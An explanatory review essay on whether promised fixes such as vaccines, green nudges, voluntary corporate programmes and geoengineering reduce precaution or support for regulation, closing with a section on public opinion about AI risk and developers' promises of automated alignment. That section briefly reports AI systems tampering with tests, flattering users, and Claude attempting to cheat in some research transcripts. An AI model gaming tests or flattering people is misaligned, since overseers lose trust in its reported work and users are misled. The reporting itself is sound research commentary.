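Andersson, Campos-Mercade and colleagues surveyed 1,617 people between 10 and 13 December 2020 for *Anticipation of COVID-19 Vaccines Reduces Social Distancing* (2020). The sample matched the Swedish population in age, gender and region. Britain had just started vaccinating. Sweden had fewer compulsory restrictions than the United States or other European countries, so social distancing there depended more on people's own choices.

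Everyone in the survey read that some vaccines were more than 90 per cent effective, that vaccination had begun in some countries, and that the EU would probably approve the first vaccine by the end of the month. They also read the likely timetable for Sweden. A randomly chosen half read this at the start, and the other half read it after answering the questions about their behaviour.

Participants rated ten intentions on a scale from 1 to 7. Seven were about everyday life, such as avoiding social contact, keeping two metres away from others and washing their hands more often. The other three were about what they would do if they had mild symptoms the next day: isolate themselves, tell the people they had met, and wear a mask if they had to go out.

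People who had read about the vaccines scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on average (p < 0.01), with similar drops across the ten questions. This figure measures each answer against the spread of answers to the same question. People's averages over the ten questions vary less than their answers to any one question, so the drop is larger when measured against the spread of those averages. The published standard error implies a drop of about a quarter of a standard deviation on that measure.

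Andersson and colleagues also described nine versions of a voluntary stay-at-home programme, which differed in how many weeks it lasted, how many hours people could go out and how much the government paid them. Reading about the vaccines lowered the likelihood of taking part by 4 percentage points, or 0.12 standard deviations. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.02 to 0.22 standard deviations, so the fall could be trivial or fairly large.

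The researchers attribute both falls to optimism. Reading about the vaccines made people agree more strongly (by 0.15 standard deviations, p < 0.05) that life would start to look normal by February 2021. Readers also expected the pandemic to last fewer months, but that difference could be due to chance.

The experiment shows that vaccine news made people more hopeful. The claim that hope then made them less careful rests on a correlation between optimism and carelessness, the same weakness as in the carbon removal study's indirect effects. Optimism may not have caused the carelessness, because people who are tired of staying at home could persuade themselves that the pandemic is nearly over.

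The order of the questions is another problem. The vaccine group said when they expected life to return to normal before they described their intentions, while the comparison group said so afterwards. Andersson and colleagues suggest that thinking about ordinary life could make people impatient, so the question itself may have made the vaccine group impatient, whatever they had read. A salience control would have separated this effect from that of the vaccine text by asking another group the same questions about the pandemic's length after a text about the virus that didn't mention vaccines.

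All the outcomes were stated intentions, and the stay-at-home programme was hypothetical. People who give careful answers to such questions are also more likely to buy masks and look for information about the virus, so the answers do reflect how careful people are. But that doesn't show that a person whose answer drops by a fraction of a point after reading about vaccines will go to more parties the following week.

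The experiment may also understate the effect of the news. Vaccines were headline news, so the comparison group probably already knew most of what was in the text. In that case, the 0.19 measures the effect of a reminder, and people may already have relaxed when they first heard the news.

### Was it a mistake to relax?

A vaccine that is nearly ready can make short-term caution more worthwhile. Without one, a person who avoids infection this winter may catch the virus next year anyway. If she can be vaccinated in the spring, avoiding infection until then may mean avoiding it altogether.

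Suppose that a careless person has a 15 per cent chance of infection this winter and a careful person has a 5 per cent chance. Suppose also that anyone who escapes this winter has a 60 per cent chance of infection later if there is no vaccine, and a 6 per cent chance if there is one. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore second infections.) Without a vaccine, the total chances of infection are:

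- careless: 15% + (85% × 60%) = 66%
- careful: 5% + (95% × 60%) = 62%

With a vaccine, they are:

- careless: 15% + (85% × 6%) = 20.1%
- careful: 5% + (95% × 6%) = 10.7%

Being careful this winter lowers the total risk by 4 percentage points without a vaccine and by 9.4 points with one. The vaccine also shortens the sacrifice, since she can stop in the spring. Andersson and colleagues cite economic models that use this reasoning and conclude that the Swedes did not react as forward-looking people would.

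People still had good reason to feel safer, since the vaccine in the example cuts even the careless person's risk by more than two thirds. But they would be wrong to infer that care matters less this winter because the overall danger has fallen.

The answer would be different for a cure. If doctors could soon treat every infection, catching the virus now would do less harm, so taking a few more risks might make sense. A vaccine, by contrast, doesn't help someone who is already ill. Whether people should relax depends partly on whether the fix repairs harm that has already happened.

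Climate technologies differ in the same way. Carbon removal, unlike solar geoengineering, could in principle undo today's emissions, so someone who was certain it would arrive cheaply and at scale would have a fair reason to cut emissions less now. But both technologies are much less certain than a vaccine that regulators are about to approve.

### An easy policy beside a carbon tax

A "nudge" is a policy that changes how options are presented without banning or taxing any of them. For example, a government can require power companies to enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless the customers opt out. Many people keep the default, so more customers end up with green electricity, at almost no cost to anyone.

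*The Hidden Cost of Nudging* describes why three researchers tested whether nudges undermine stronger policies. The economist Richard Thaler, a leading advocate of nudges, had pointed out that critics who worried about this cited only a newspaper column. The researchers ran six experiments in the United States, mostly with people who do small paid tasks online.

In the first study, 201 people read about the green default and a carbon tax of $40 a ton, then imagined being policymakers. Some could only accept or reject the tax, and 70 per cent of them accepted it. Others could choose the tax, the green default, both or neither, and 55 per cent of them chose the tax, alone or with the default. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 2 to 29 percentage points.

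The later experiments varied this test. In the first four rows of the table below, the second group could choose the nudge as well as the tax. In the last three rows, the first group decided about the tax before reading about the nudge, and the second group decided about the nudge before the tax.

| Experiment | Support for the tax, first group | Support for the tax, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the first experiment | 72% | 63% |
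| Tax described as painful | 46% | 38% |
| Painful tax, green energy nudge | 45% | 26% |
| Painful tax, pension nudge | 44% | 44% |
| Order of decisions varied | 61% | 43% |
| Graduates of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Order varied again | 70% | 60% |

The first two falls in the table and the last are not statistically significant on their own. But support for the tax fell every time the nudge addressed the same problem, and the pooled estimate for the environmental experiments is a fall of 0.30 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.37). The same team ran these replications, with much the same materials and hypothetical decisions, so they are weaker evidence than a replication by sceptics would be.

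The pension nudge helps rule out the explanation that people just dislike passing two policies at once. Deciding on the tax first did not lower support for the nudge, so the crowding out went in only one direction.

Just reading about the green nudge did not lower support for the tax. In the experiment with the pension nudge, everyone read about either the green energy nudge or the pension nudge before deciding on the tax. Among those who could choose only the tax, support was 45 per cent after reading about green energy and 44 per cent after reading about pensions. Support fell to 26 per cent only when people could choose the green nudge. Reading about a climate technology may likewise not change people's support, because they can't yet choose the technology in place of a tax.

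Many participants also thought the green default nudge would cut emissions at least as much as the tax, although the tax would cut them far more. In the final experiment, one group learned before choosing that the nudge would have only a small total effect and that most carbon emissions come from other sources. In that group, 72 per cent supported the tax, compared with 60 per cent of those who read about the nudge without this information (p = 0.024). The information hardly changed support for the nudge.

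Telling people that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes was just as effective, raising support for the carbon tax to 73 per cent. This result is harder to interpret, because a tax offset by cuts to other taxes should be more popular whether or not anyone mentions a nudge. The correction has the same problem to a lesser degree. Learning where most emissions come from might by itself raise support for a carbon tax, and everyone who received that information had already considered the nudge. The researchers showed that honest information can restore support to roughly its original level, but not that it does so by undoing the crowding out.

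### When companies regulate themselves

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. They studied voluntary environmental programmes, in which firms agree to limit the damage they do even though no law requires it. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation.

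Activists and officials responded in the same direction as the voters, even though a committed activist might be expected to see through a modest concession, and an official to know how little it would achieve. Including these groups matters because most experiments on promised fixes question only the general public.

The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. That makes sense if people want regulation mainly to stop the worst firms from undercutting the rest, since a programme that includes every firm seems to prevent that. The need for full participation also limits how useful the tactic is to any one company, which can't get all the others to join on its own.

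In a piece for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019), Malhotra explained why firms might do more than the law requires. By doing so, they can signal to citizens, activists and politicians that they are already dealing with the problem and that costly regulation is unnecessary. Spending a little on a voluntary programme may save a firm a lot if it prevents a strict law.

Less demand for regulation isn't necessarily a mistake here either. If the programme cuts pollution, a law has less left to prevent, and regulation has costs. It is a mistake if people treat a modest programme as though it did most of what a strict law would do, or if the companies quietly drop the programme once a law is no longer likely.

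When firms announce changes to their practices, however, some people become *more* supportive of a law that would require those practices, though this depends on their politics. Both results may hold because the effect depends on how much the law requires. Voluntary action might increase support for a law that requires only what leading firms already do, because the law looks feasible and cheap, but reduce support for one that requires much more, because it looks excessive after the firms have made an effort.

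### Faith in scientific progress

Confidence in science in general, not just in a particular technology, might also weaken precaution. Meijers and Rutjens tested this in four small experiments in the Netherlands, published as *Affirming belief in scientific progress reduces environmentally friendly behaviour* (2014). An earlier account in Rutjens's doctoral thesis, *Start making sense* (2012), gives the details.

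Students read one of two invented newspaper articles. One reported that science was advancing quickly against cancer and HIV and was solving climate problems with inventions such as electric cars and floating cities. The other acknowledged scientific progress but stressed that it is often too slow for urgent problems and that electric cars still need energy.

In one experiment with 41 students, those who read the confident article had less environmentally friendly attitudes and intentions, averaging 5.15 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.95 for the others (p = 0.003). They also chose fewer organic products on an imaginary shopping trip, about two out of six compared with three. Pacific Standard's *Faith in Scientific Progress Decreases Eco-Friendly Behavior* reported the shopping result without qualification, but in the thesis it was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

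In another experiment, 84 students imagined running a factory that polluted the air. They could run filters for any share of the time, and each extra tenth of the time cost €0.2 million. Students who had read the doubtful article ran the filters 83 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for those who had read the confident article. The difference disappeared among students who had first recalled an event they had full control over.

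Meijers and Rutjens explain this by a need to see the world as orderly. They argue that people who trust science to keep things under control have less need to restore order through their own actions, such as saving energy. Recalling a moment of control meets the same need, so it should remove the effect, and it did. This explanation differs from a lower sense of threat, although a reader who thinks engineers are solving climate change would presumably feel less threatened too. The students' belief that randomness rules our lives doesn't distinguish the two explanations very well.

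The size of the effect in the experiment with 41 students is a reason to doubt it. The two groups' attitudes differed by about one standard deviation, several times the effect of telling Swedes that a vaccine was weeks away. With about 20 people in each group, a difference would have to reach roughly 0.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant. Small experiments that reach significance therefore tend to exaggerate the true effect, often badly.

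The experiments with the newspaper articles also had no neutral group, so the confident article may have had no effect while the doubtful one prompted students to act. The British Psychological Society's *Want people to care about the environment?* advises science communicators not to present science as an unstoppable force. That advice is sensible for the sake of accuracy, but these results don't show that an accurate, hopeful article would do harm.

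*A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) tested the effect of news that the world was making progress in cutting emissions. In 2014, global emissions had stopped growing for the first time in 40 years, and some commentators thought such good news would motivate a public tired of gloom. In the main experiment, 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about the rate of progress.

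The optimistic message made climate change seem less of a personal risk and less distressing than the pessimistic one did, so it motivated people less to help cut emissions. It also did not make people feel more able to make a difference, which its supporters had hoped it would do.

The main comparison is again between good news and bad news. Bad news motivated people more, but that doesn't establish that good news makes people do less than they would have done with no message. Good news about emissions also differs from a promised fix because it suggests that precaution is working. If it still makes people feel less urgency than bad news does, the reason may be relief more than a belief that a technology will replace their efforts.

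However, people whose hope rests on current efforts tend to support climate policy more, while wishful thinking goes with less engagement. These are correlations, and committed people may find more to be hopeful about.

News about adaptation, such as sea walls and heat-resistant crops, could lower support for mitigation by making climate damage seem manageable, or raise it by reminding people that the damage is coming. To test this, an experiment would need to have everyone read about the same floods and heatwaves but only some people read about adaptation. The German experiment on carbon offsets can't be used to measure the effect because all its participants read about ways of adapting, and the historical precedent Lin cited has no comparison group. Adaptation is also expensive, and many losses would occur despite it, so a description that includes the cost gives readers little reason to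 think they can ignore emissions.

### Four features that may explain the differences

How people react to a promised fix may depend on how soon it will come, how sure it seems, how painless it looks, and whether they can have it instead of precaution. This is an inference from comparing separate experiments, none of which varied all four features. The entries below are judgements about what participants read.

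| Fix | How soon | How sure | How painless | Instead of precaution? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | Weeks or months | Very | Very, compared with isolation | Not yet | People intended to take less care |
| Green energy default | At once | Most thought it effective | Almost entirely | Yes, if people chose it alone | Support for a carbon tax fell |
| Companies' own measures | Already in place | Real but modest | Yes, for voters | Yes | Demand for strict regulation fell |
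| Scientific progress in general | Fairly soon | Confident article | Yes | Implied | Greener attitudes after the doubtful article |
| Solar geoengineering, balanced text | Unclear | Doubtful | No, it has serious risks | Left open | Average support hardly changed |
| Solar geoengineering as a major solution | Unclear | Confident article | More so | Yes | Worry fell, and support seems to have fallen with it |

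Support for precaution generally falls when a fix has several of these features and holds steady when it has few. The vaccine was close, reliable and far more pleasant than months of isolation, whereas particles in the stratosphere have none of those advantages when they are described in a balanced way.

No single feature seems necessary, though. The Swedes intended to take less care even though nobody suggested that the vaccine could replace distancing in December. Americans who read that geoengineering was a major solution worried less even though it was far from ready. Painlessness doesn't seem to be enough by itself, since carbon removal sounds much gentler than geoengineering but had little effect in the larger follow-up experiments.

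The best evidence on any single feature of a fix concerns how certain and large its effect seems. Support for the carbon tax was no longer low when people learned that the green default would achieve little, even though the default was still just as quick and painless. The experiments on voluntary programmes are consistent with this, because a programme that covers a whole industry looks more like a complete solution than one that covers a few firms.

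There is less evidence that people embrace an alternative more readily when the precaution is more painful. In the experiment that tested this, adding the nudge lowered support for the tax by about 8 percentage points whether the researchers described the tax in mild terms or as painful. Support fell by more in the next experiment, which also used the painful description, so the question remains open.

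The studies also differ in ways unrelated to the fix. The Swedes were describing their own habits after nine months of a pandemic, and many must have wanted to drop them. The Americans were voting on a hypothetical carbon tax. People eager to see their friends may relax at the first good news, whereas people's views on a carbon tax depend on their politics, and they can keep those views without giving anything up. A third possibility is that the contrast comes partly from the comparison groups, since a confident article will look more harmful when compared with a gloomy article than with a neutral one.

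A single experiment could separate the effects of the four features by describing the same invented technology in different ways. Each feature would have two versions, such as "ready next year" or "ready in thirty years", which makes 16 combinations. Researchers wouldn't need a large group for each combination, because half the participants would read each version of each feature. About 3,100 people would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations due to any one feature. Testing whether two features together reduce support for precaution by more than the sum of their separate effects would take many more people.

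## Do people and policymakers expect others to relax?

Some do. In Britain, people who cared about nature and other people's welfare were especially likely to say that geoengineering would make others do less about climate change. In an American experimental game, players acting as policymakers often withheld a harmless technology, apparently because they feared that the other players would stop contributing, but those players contributed just as much when the technology was in use.

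The fear that others will relax can hold back a useful technology even if nobody does. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* (Corner and Pidgeon, 2014) cites the philosopher Christopher Preston, who thought this fear explained why scientists and politicians had said so little about geoengineering before 2006.

People may also cut their own effort because they expect others to. Someone might be willing to fly less as long as her neighbours do the same. If she thinks news of geoengineering will lead them to fly more, she may see little point in flying less herself. But she could also decide to do more to make up for their expected lack of effort.

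### A warning from Professor North

Corner and Pidgeon showed a factsheet on climate change to 610 people, chosen to match the British population. It presented geoengineering as a third option beside cutting emissions and adapting, and mentioned that it probably carried serious risks. It ended with a quotation from an invented scientist, Professor North, which came in three versions:

- In the warning, he feared that talk of a "Plan B" would distract people from cutting emissions, and that some countries would use it as an excuse.
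- In the welcome, he was pleased that people could carry on driving and flying without green taxes.
- In the control version, he only described the technology.

Participants found the warning more convincing than either of the others. But both the warning and the welcome assume that geoengineering would reduce other climate action, and they differ on whether that would be bad. So the result is stronger evidence that people dislike the idea of less action than that they expect it. The welcome also dismissed the risks ("we can deal with these as they arise"), which may have put some participants off.

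Participants were more likely to agree that geoengineering made them less inclined to change their own behaviour if they were sceptical about climate change, had a higher socio-economic status, or highly valued wealth, power and status. Those who expected *others* to lose motivation tended to be less sceptical, more likely to belong to an environmental group, and more concerned about nature and other people's welfare. They also tended to expect politicians to neglect other climate policies.

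Corner and Pidgeon conclude that geoengineering may reduce the motivation of wealthier, more self-oriented sceptics. This is possible, but their analysis shows who was more likely to agree, not how many people did. Everyone in the experiment had read about geoengineering, so there was no comparison with people who hadn't. A sceptic who never meant to fly less could also truthfully say that he feels no inclination to, even though geoengineering hadn't changed his motivation.

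Reading the warning made people more likely to say that others would relax, by roughly 0.23 standard deviations compared with the control version. It didn't significantly change what they said about themselves or about politicians. Campaigners who warn of moral hazard may therefore lead people to expect that others will relax, without making anyone relax. This conclusion is tentative because the effect was modest and the researchers tested several outcomes.

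### People who agree with both statements

Many surveys have found that people expect geoengineering to weaken society's efforts to cut emissions. Mahajan, Tingley and Wagner (2018), in *Fast, cheap, and imperfect?*, give a reason to distrust those findings. In a 2016 survey of 1,000 Americans, they asked a random half whether they agreed that knowing about solar geoengineering would motivate society to cut emissions *more*, and the other half whether they agreed that it would motivate society to cut emissions *less*. Both halves tended to agree with the statement they were given.

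People tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which psychologists call acquiescence bias. Earlier surveys had usually asked only about cutting emissions less, so they probably overstated how many people expect others to relax. Corner and Pidgeon's statements about relaxing had the same one-sided wording. This bias might also explain why people in their study who valued wealth and power were more likely to say both that geoengineering made them less inclined to act and that it made climate change seem more dangerous. The effect of the warning is safer evidence, because everyone rated the same statements and only the quotation differed.

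Mahajan and colleagues also asked people how important various features of solar geoengineering were to their opinion of it. Those who gave more weight to the risk of weakening society's motivation were, if anything, slightly more supportive of research. Each one-point increase in importance was associated with about 0.10 points more support, both on four-point scales, though chance could explain this (p < 0.1). Their support for using the technology hardly differed from other people's.

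So people who worry about moral hazard don't necessarily want to stop research, and some may want it because they are worried. Overall, 81 per cent of respondents supported research and 67 per cent supported use. These questions also asked people to agree or disagree, so both figures may be somewhat too high.

### A game in which someone else can overdo it

In a survey, people can say what they expect of others without having to act on it. Cherry and colleagues had 120 students at an American university play a game for real money in groups of three. Unlike the people in the carbon-tax survey, who answered alone, each player's earnings depended on what the others did. A round with geoengineering went as follows:

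1. Each player received 100 units of an experimental currency and decided how much to invest in mitigation. The more the group invested, the less every member lost in a coming disaster.
2. The players saw how much mitigation they had achieved together.
3. Each player chose a level of geoengineering, which was free. The highest level that anyone chose applied to the whole group.
4. The players took their losses. Geoengineering could reduce these but not remove them, and too much of it was as much a problem as too little. Different players did best at different levels.

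The students played 15 rounds and joined a new group each time, so nobody could build up a reputation. Two randomly drawn rounds determined their pay, which averaged about $21. Of the 120 students, 57 had the geoengineering option from the sixth round on, and the other 63 never had it.

In the first five rounds, when the game was the same for everyone, the average investment was about 48 units in both sets of players. In the last ten rounds, it was 32.6 units among players without geoengineering and 41.0 among those with it (p = 0.029). Investment usually declines as people repeat a game like this, and geoengineering seems to have slowed the decline.

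Cherry and colleagues suggest that players invested more to protect themselves from someone else's geoengineering. This was a real danger, since groups ended up with about 25 per cent too much geoengineering on average, usually because of the player who preferred the most. But players may also have invested more because a new option in the sixth round revived their interest, and the comparison players had no such interruption. The result also comes from only eight sessions. Students in the same session kept meeting one another, so their decisions are weaker evidence than those of 120 unconnected people would be.

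### One round in tokens

Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2023), in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering*, modelled the technology's danger more simply. In the basic version, four players start with 50 tokens each. Each token a player contributes protects 1 per cent of everyone's remaining tokens, so a group that contributes 100 tokens avoids the disaster completely.

Say each player contributes 20 tokens. The group has contributed 80, which protects 80 per cent of what is left, and each player keeps:

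(50 − 20) × 80% = 24 tokens

If each player had contributed 25 tokens, the group would have reached 100 and everyone would have kept 25. But each player is tempted to give less. If three contribute 25 and the fourth contributes only 15, the total is 90, so the fourth keeps 35 × 90% = 31.5 tokens and the others keep 25 × 90% = 22.5.

With geoengineering, a group that falls short of 100 gets a second chance. Any player can use the technology, at no cost, on behalf of everyone. If it works, all four keep every token they have left, and if it fails, they lose everything. The players know the odds before they contribute. In the group that contributed 80 tokens, each player has 30 left and can keep 24 for certain if nobody uses the technology. If someone does, each player will have on average:

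- 30 × 90% = 27 tokens if it has a 90 per cent chance of working
- 30 × 50% = 15 tokens if it has a 50 per cent chance

Using it is a good bet at 90 per cent and a bad one at 50 per cent, but a single reckless player can impose the bad bet on the other three. The group can prevent this only by reaching 100 tokens.

The researchers ran the game with 104 people, who earned an average of about $20. The results below include rounds in which some players started with more tokens than others.

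| Chance that geoengineering works | Average group contribution | Groups that reached 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No geoengineering | 77.9 | 7.7% |
| 90% | 65.4 | 8.3% |
| 50% | 93.2 | 36.1% |
| 30% | 92.3 | 33.3% |
| 10% | 95.0 | 38.9% |

Contributions rose when the technology was risky and fell by about 16 per cent when it was very likely to work. The fall was not statistically significant, but the analysis had only 36 group results. Contributing less would also have made sense in that case, because if nobody contributes and the technology has a 90 per cent chance of working, each player ends up with 45 tokens on average, far more than the 25 they get from full cooperation. In the Swedish vaccine experiment, the fix was also very likely to work, and people intended to take less care.

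Cherry and colleagues suspect that players contributed more because they feared a rogue member of the group. That fear would have been reasonable, because when the technology had a 50 per cent chance of working and the group had fallen short, about 15 per cent of players chose to use it. If four players decide independently, the chance that at least one uses it is 1 − 0.85⁴, or nearly half. But these players seem to have feared that someone would use the technology recklessly, which is different from expecting others to relax.

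### Policymakers who didn't trust the citizens

*Climate Games* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2024) describes an experiment on the expectation that others will relax, which the same researchers first reported in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022). They recruited players online and put them in groups of five. Four players in each group were "citizens", who each had 100 tokens worth a cent apiece. The citizens would lose everything in a disaster unless they contributed a total of 160 tokens, an average of 40 each.

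The fifth player, the "policymaker", had 60 tokens to lose and couldn't contribute. The policymaker learned the chance that geoengineering would work, which was 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent, and decided whether to use it. Using it was free, and it would either prevent the disaster completely or have no effect. Before contributing, the citizens learned whether the policymaker had used it, but not its chance of working or whether it had worked.

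The citizens contributed the same amount either way, but the policymakers behaved as if they expected contributions to fall. When geoengineering had a 90 per cent chance of working, 99 per cent of policymakers used it, but only 39 per cent did when it had a 10 per cent chance.

An example with invented beliefs shows why a distrustful policymaker would choose like this. She thinks the citizens have an 80 per cent chance of reaching 160 tokens if she leaves geoengineering alone, and a 70 per cent chance if she uses it. The disaster happens only if the citizens fall short and geoengineering fails, so she puts the chance of avoiding it at:

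- without geoengineering: 80%
- with geoengineering that has a 10% chance of working: 1 − (30% × 90%) = 73%
- with geoengineering that has a 90% chance of working: 1 − (30% × 10%) = 97%

She therefore uses the reliable technology and holds back the unreliable one. If she is wrong and the citizens wouldn't have relaxed, her distrust leaves the group's chances at 80 per cent, when the unreliable technology would have raised them to 82.

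That small cost makes the result less worrying. It also means that some policymakers may simply have thought a 10 per cent chance wasn't worth bothering with. The abstract's claim that policymakers "do not use geoengineering" is too strong, since nearly all of them used it when it was likely to work. But a real technology with a 10 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe could be well worth having, and most of these players turned down that chance even though it was free and harmless.

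Andrews and colleagues ran a second experiment to check whether the citizens had kept up their contributions only because they knew the possible odds. Some citizens had no information about the odds and could be as optimistic as they liked. Others played without a policymaker and never heard of geoengineering. Citizens generally contributed about 50 tokens in every condition, and only slightly less where the instructions mentioned geoengineering.

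### Do the experts relax?

Policymakers learn about these technologies mainly from researchers, who may be too optimistic about their own field. In *Do climate engineering experts display moral-hazard behaviour?*, Merk, Pönitzsch and Rehdanz (2018) asked 253 climate researchers to divide a global climate budget for the years up to 2030. On average, the researchers gave 54 per cent to cutting emissions, 28 per cent to adaptation, 12 per cent to carbon removal, and 5 per cent to solar geoengineering and related methods.

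Specialists in solar geoengineering gave an estimated 3.2 percentage points more to emission cuts than other researchers did, and specialists in carbon removal gave 3.6 points less. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the estimate for removal specialists is imprecise, and the true gap could be nearly 10 points. Adaptation specialists gave clearly less to emission cuts, by 11 points. Researchers generally favoured their own subject, so a small gap for removal specialists wouldn't necessarily mean that the technology had given them a false sense of security.

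These comparisons are between people who chose their fields, so they can't show how studying geoengineering affects people. About half the researchers worked at German institutions, where a large research programme was set up to assess the technologies rather than develop them. Merk and colleagues also point out that budget shares, like those in the direct air capture survey, can't show whether people want to spend less overall.

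Like the American public, the researchers were worried but supported research. More than nine in ten thought the risks of spraying particles into the stratosphere were large, and about as many supported studying it in laboratories and with computer models. But 85 per cent opposed testing it in the atmosphere on a global scale.

### Players are not governments

Students investing 100 units in a game are a poor model of how governments behave. Ministers answer to voters, listen to lobbyists and negotiate with other countries for years, whereas the players in both of the games by Cherry and colleagues couldn't talk to one another. The online participants who played policymakers had only 60 cents at stake, and their choices didn't affect their careers. Andrews and colleagues accept that influences outside the laboratory may strengthen or counteract the behaviour they observed.

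No one in these games made money from emissions either, so the games don't test the claim that firms use a promised fix to delay regulation. According to *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, vested interests will "surely exploit" the technology as another reason to do too little.

Researchers could test this by adapting another game in *Climate Games*, in which a leader told citizens how much they needed to pay for a flood barrier. In one version, the leader gained from exaggerating the cost. When leaders in that version named the highest possible figure, 20 per cent of citizens believed them, compared with 32 per cent when leaders had nothing to gain. Researchers could add a player who tells the citizens how likely geoengineering is to work, and who earns more when they contribute less.

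## What is known about public opinion on AI risk and promises of safe AI?

Nobody seems to have tested whether a promise that AI will make AI safe changes people's support for regulating it. The closest experiments tested warnings about AI or good news about its benefits, and the good news lowered support for regulation slightly or not at all. Polls from autumn 2026 show that most Americans want more regulation and slower development, and most distrust the people who run AI companies. But pollsters don't seem to have asked about this promise, so we don't know how many people have heard it.

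### What the developers promise

Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as its developers and users intend. It is difficult because developers train the system by rewarding answers that score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and the system can learn to score well in ways they didn't want. For example, a system rewarded when its code passes a test may learn to tamper with the test. A chatbot may learn to flatter people because they rate flattering answers highly.

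Automated alignment means using AI systems to do research on preventing such failures. They would read the literature, propose training methods, run experiments and check the results. Developers want this because AI is already speeding up the development of new models, and human safety researchers may not keep pace. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked whether language models could "be used to help align themselves".

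In August 2026 Anthropic published results from such an attempt. Claude worked on ten alignment failures, one at a time, and the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score its methods closed. For example, a method that raised a model's honesty score from 60 to 94 out of 100 would close 34 of the missing 40 points, or 85 per cent. Claude's methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure, and 85 per cent on average for deception. Methods proposed by six experienced human researchers closed 20 per cent of the gap for deception. But Claude made more than 150 attempts and could learn from each, while the humans couldn't revise theirs, so Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison.

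Anthropic calls the results "early positive signals" that this kind of training could soon become practical. It also notes that the failures were narrower than those in real products, the tests were only proxies for real misbehaviour, and nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. Claude tried to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts.

A few weeks later, OpenAI made a broader promise in *Research acceleration* (2026), writing that automated research "could help us solve alignment". It admitted in the same post that it doesn't yet know how to reach the point where AI systems safely build their own successors, and that safety work may not keep up as the systems become more capable.

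Both statements are closer to the balanced descriptions of geoengineering than to the text that called it a major solution, but a politician or headline writer could easily drop the caveats.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from other harms?

Critics of AI companies fear that talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from the harm it does now, such as spreading misinformation and reproducing social biases. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some Britons.

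Participants in three groups read five news headlines, each with a short introduction. One group read about the catastrophic risks of AI, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics.

The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected views of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

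| Question about immediate harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| How likely are they within ten years? (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How much would they matter? (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the first result, a rise in concern, remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The fall of 0.42 points in May nearly did (p = 0.051), so that experiment on its own gives some support to the critics. The June experiment was larger and didn't replicate the fall. Its p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so any fall was probably small.

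People therefore don't seem to have a fixed amount of worry about AI that one danger can use up. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this finding as evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals from other AI dangers, but says it leaves open whether such talk shifts the attention of regulators and funders. The climate experiments leave the same question open.

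The second experiment also included headlines on AI's benefits and a question about support for AI policies. The main article doesn't report how the headlines affected that support, but Hoes and Gilardi have published their data, so another researcher could check. Such a check wouldn't test the effect of promising that AI will be safe, because the headlines were about its benefits.

Some warnings also move people to act more than others. Drawing on a message test with 1,063 people, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people care more when they hear about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health than when they hear about extinction. If they are right, a promise to prevent extinction would address the danger that moves the public least of these.

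### Good news about AI and support for rules

The experiment closest to a promised fix concerns AI and the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some of their 2,142 American participants a text saying that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8 per cent by 2050, and by 40 per cent if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Others read that AI might use as much electricity as a whole country, and a control group read neither text.

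The researchers then asked people how likely they were to support stricter environmental rules for AI companies, on a scale from −100 (very unlikely) to 100 (very likely). The control group averaged about 42. The hopeful text lowered support by 4.2 points, and the gloomy one raised it by 5.4.

The abstract's claim of "lower support for regulation" after the hopeful text is too strong. If the text had no effect, chance would still produce a fall at least as large as the one observed about one time in fourteen (one-sided p = 0.069). A one-sided test is fair because Brodeur and colleagues had predicted a fall, but the result still misses the usual threshold for significance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 1.

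The change in beliefs was much larger. People who read the hopeful text rated AI's effect on the environment 20.5 points more favourably on a scale of the same length, and were 15.4 points more willing to subsidise AI-controlled heating and cooling. But the text hardly changed how strictly they wanted to regulate AI companies. Antoan and colleagues found something similar with geoengineering, where beliefs about technology changed but support for climate policy didn't.

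The experiment had no salience control, so if the hopeful text also reminded people that AI uses energy, that reminder may have hidden part of the fall.

An American experiment in May 2024 with about 3,000 people had a similar result for AI in general. People who read a mock news article on the risks of AI rated federal regulation 0.21 points more important on a seven-point scale. An article on AI's benefits made people more favourable to developing AI but didn't significantly change their rating of regulation's importance. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, so, as in the German experiment on carbon offsets, the remaining groups may not be fully alike.

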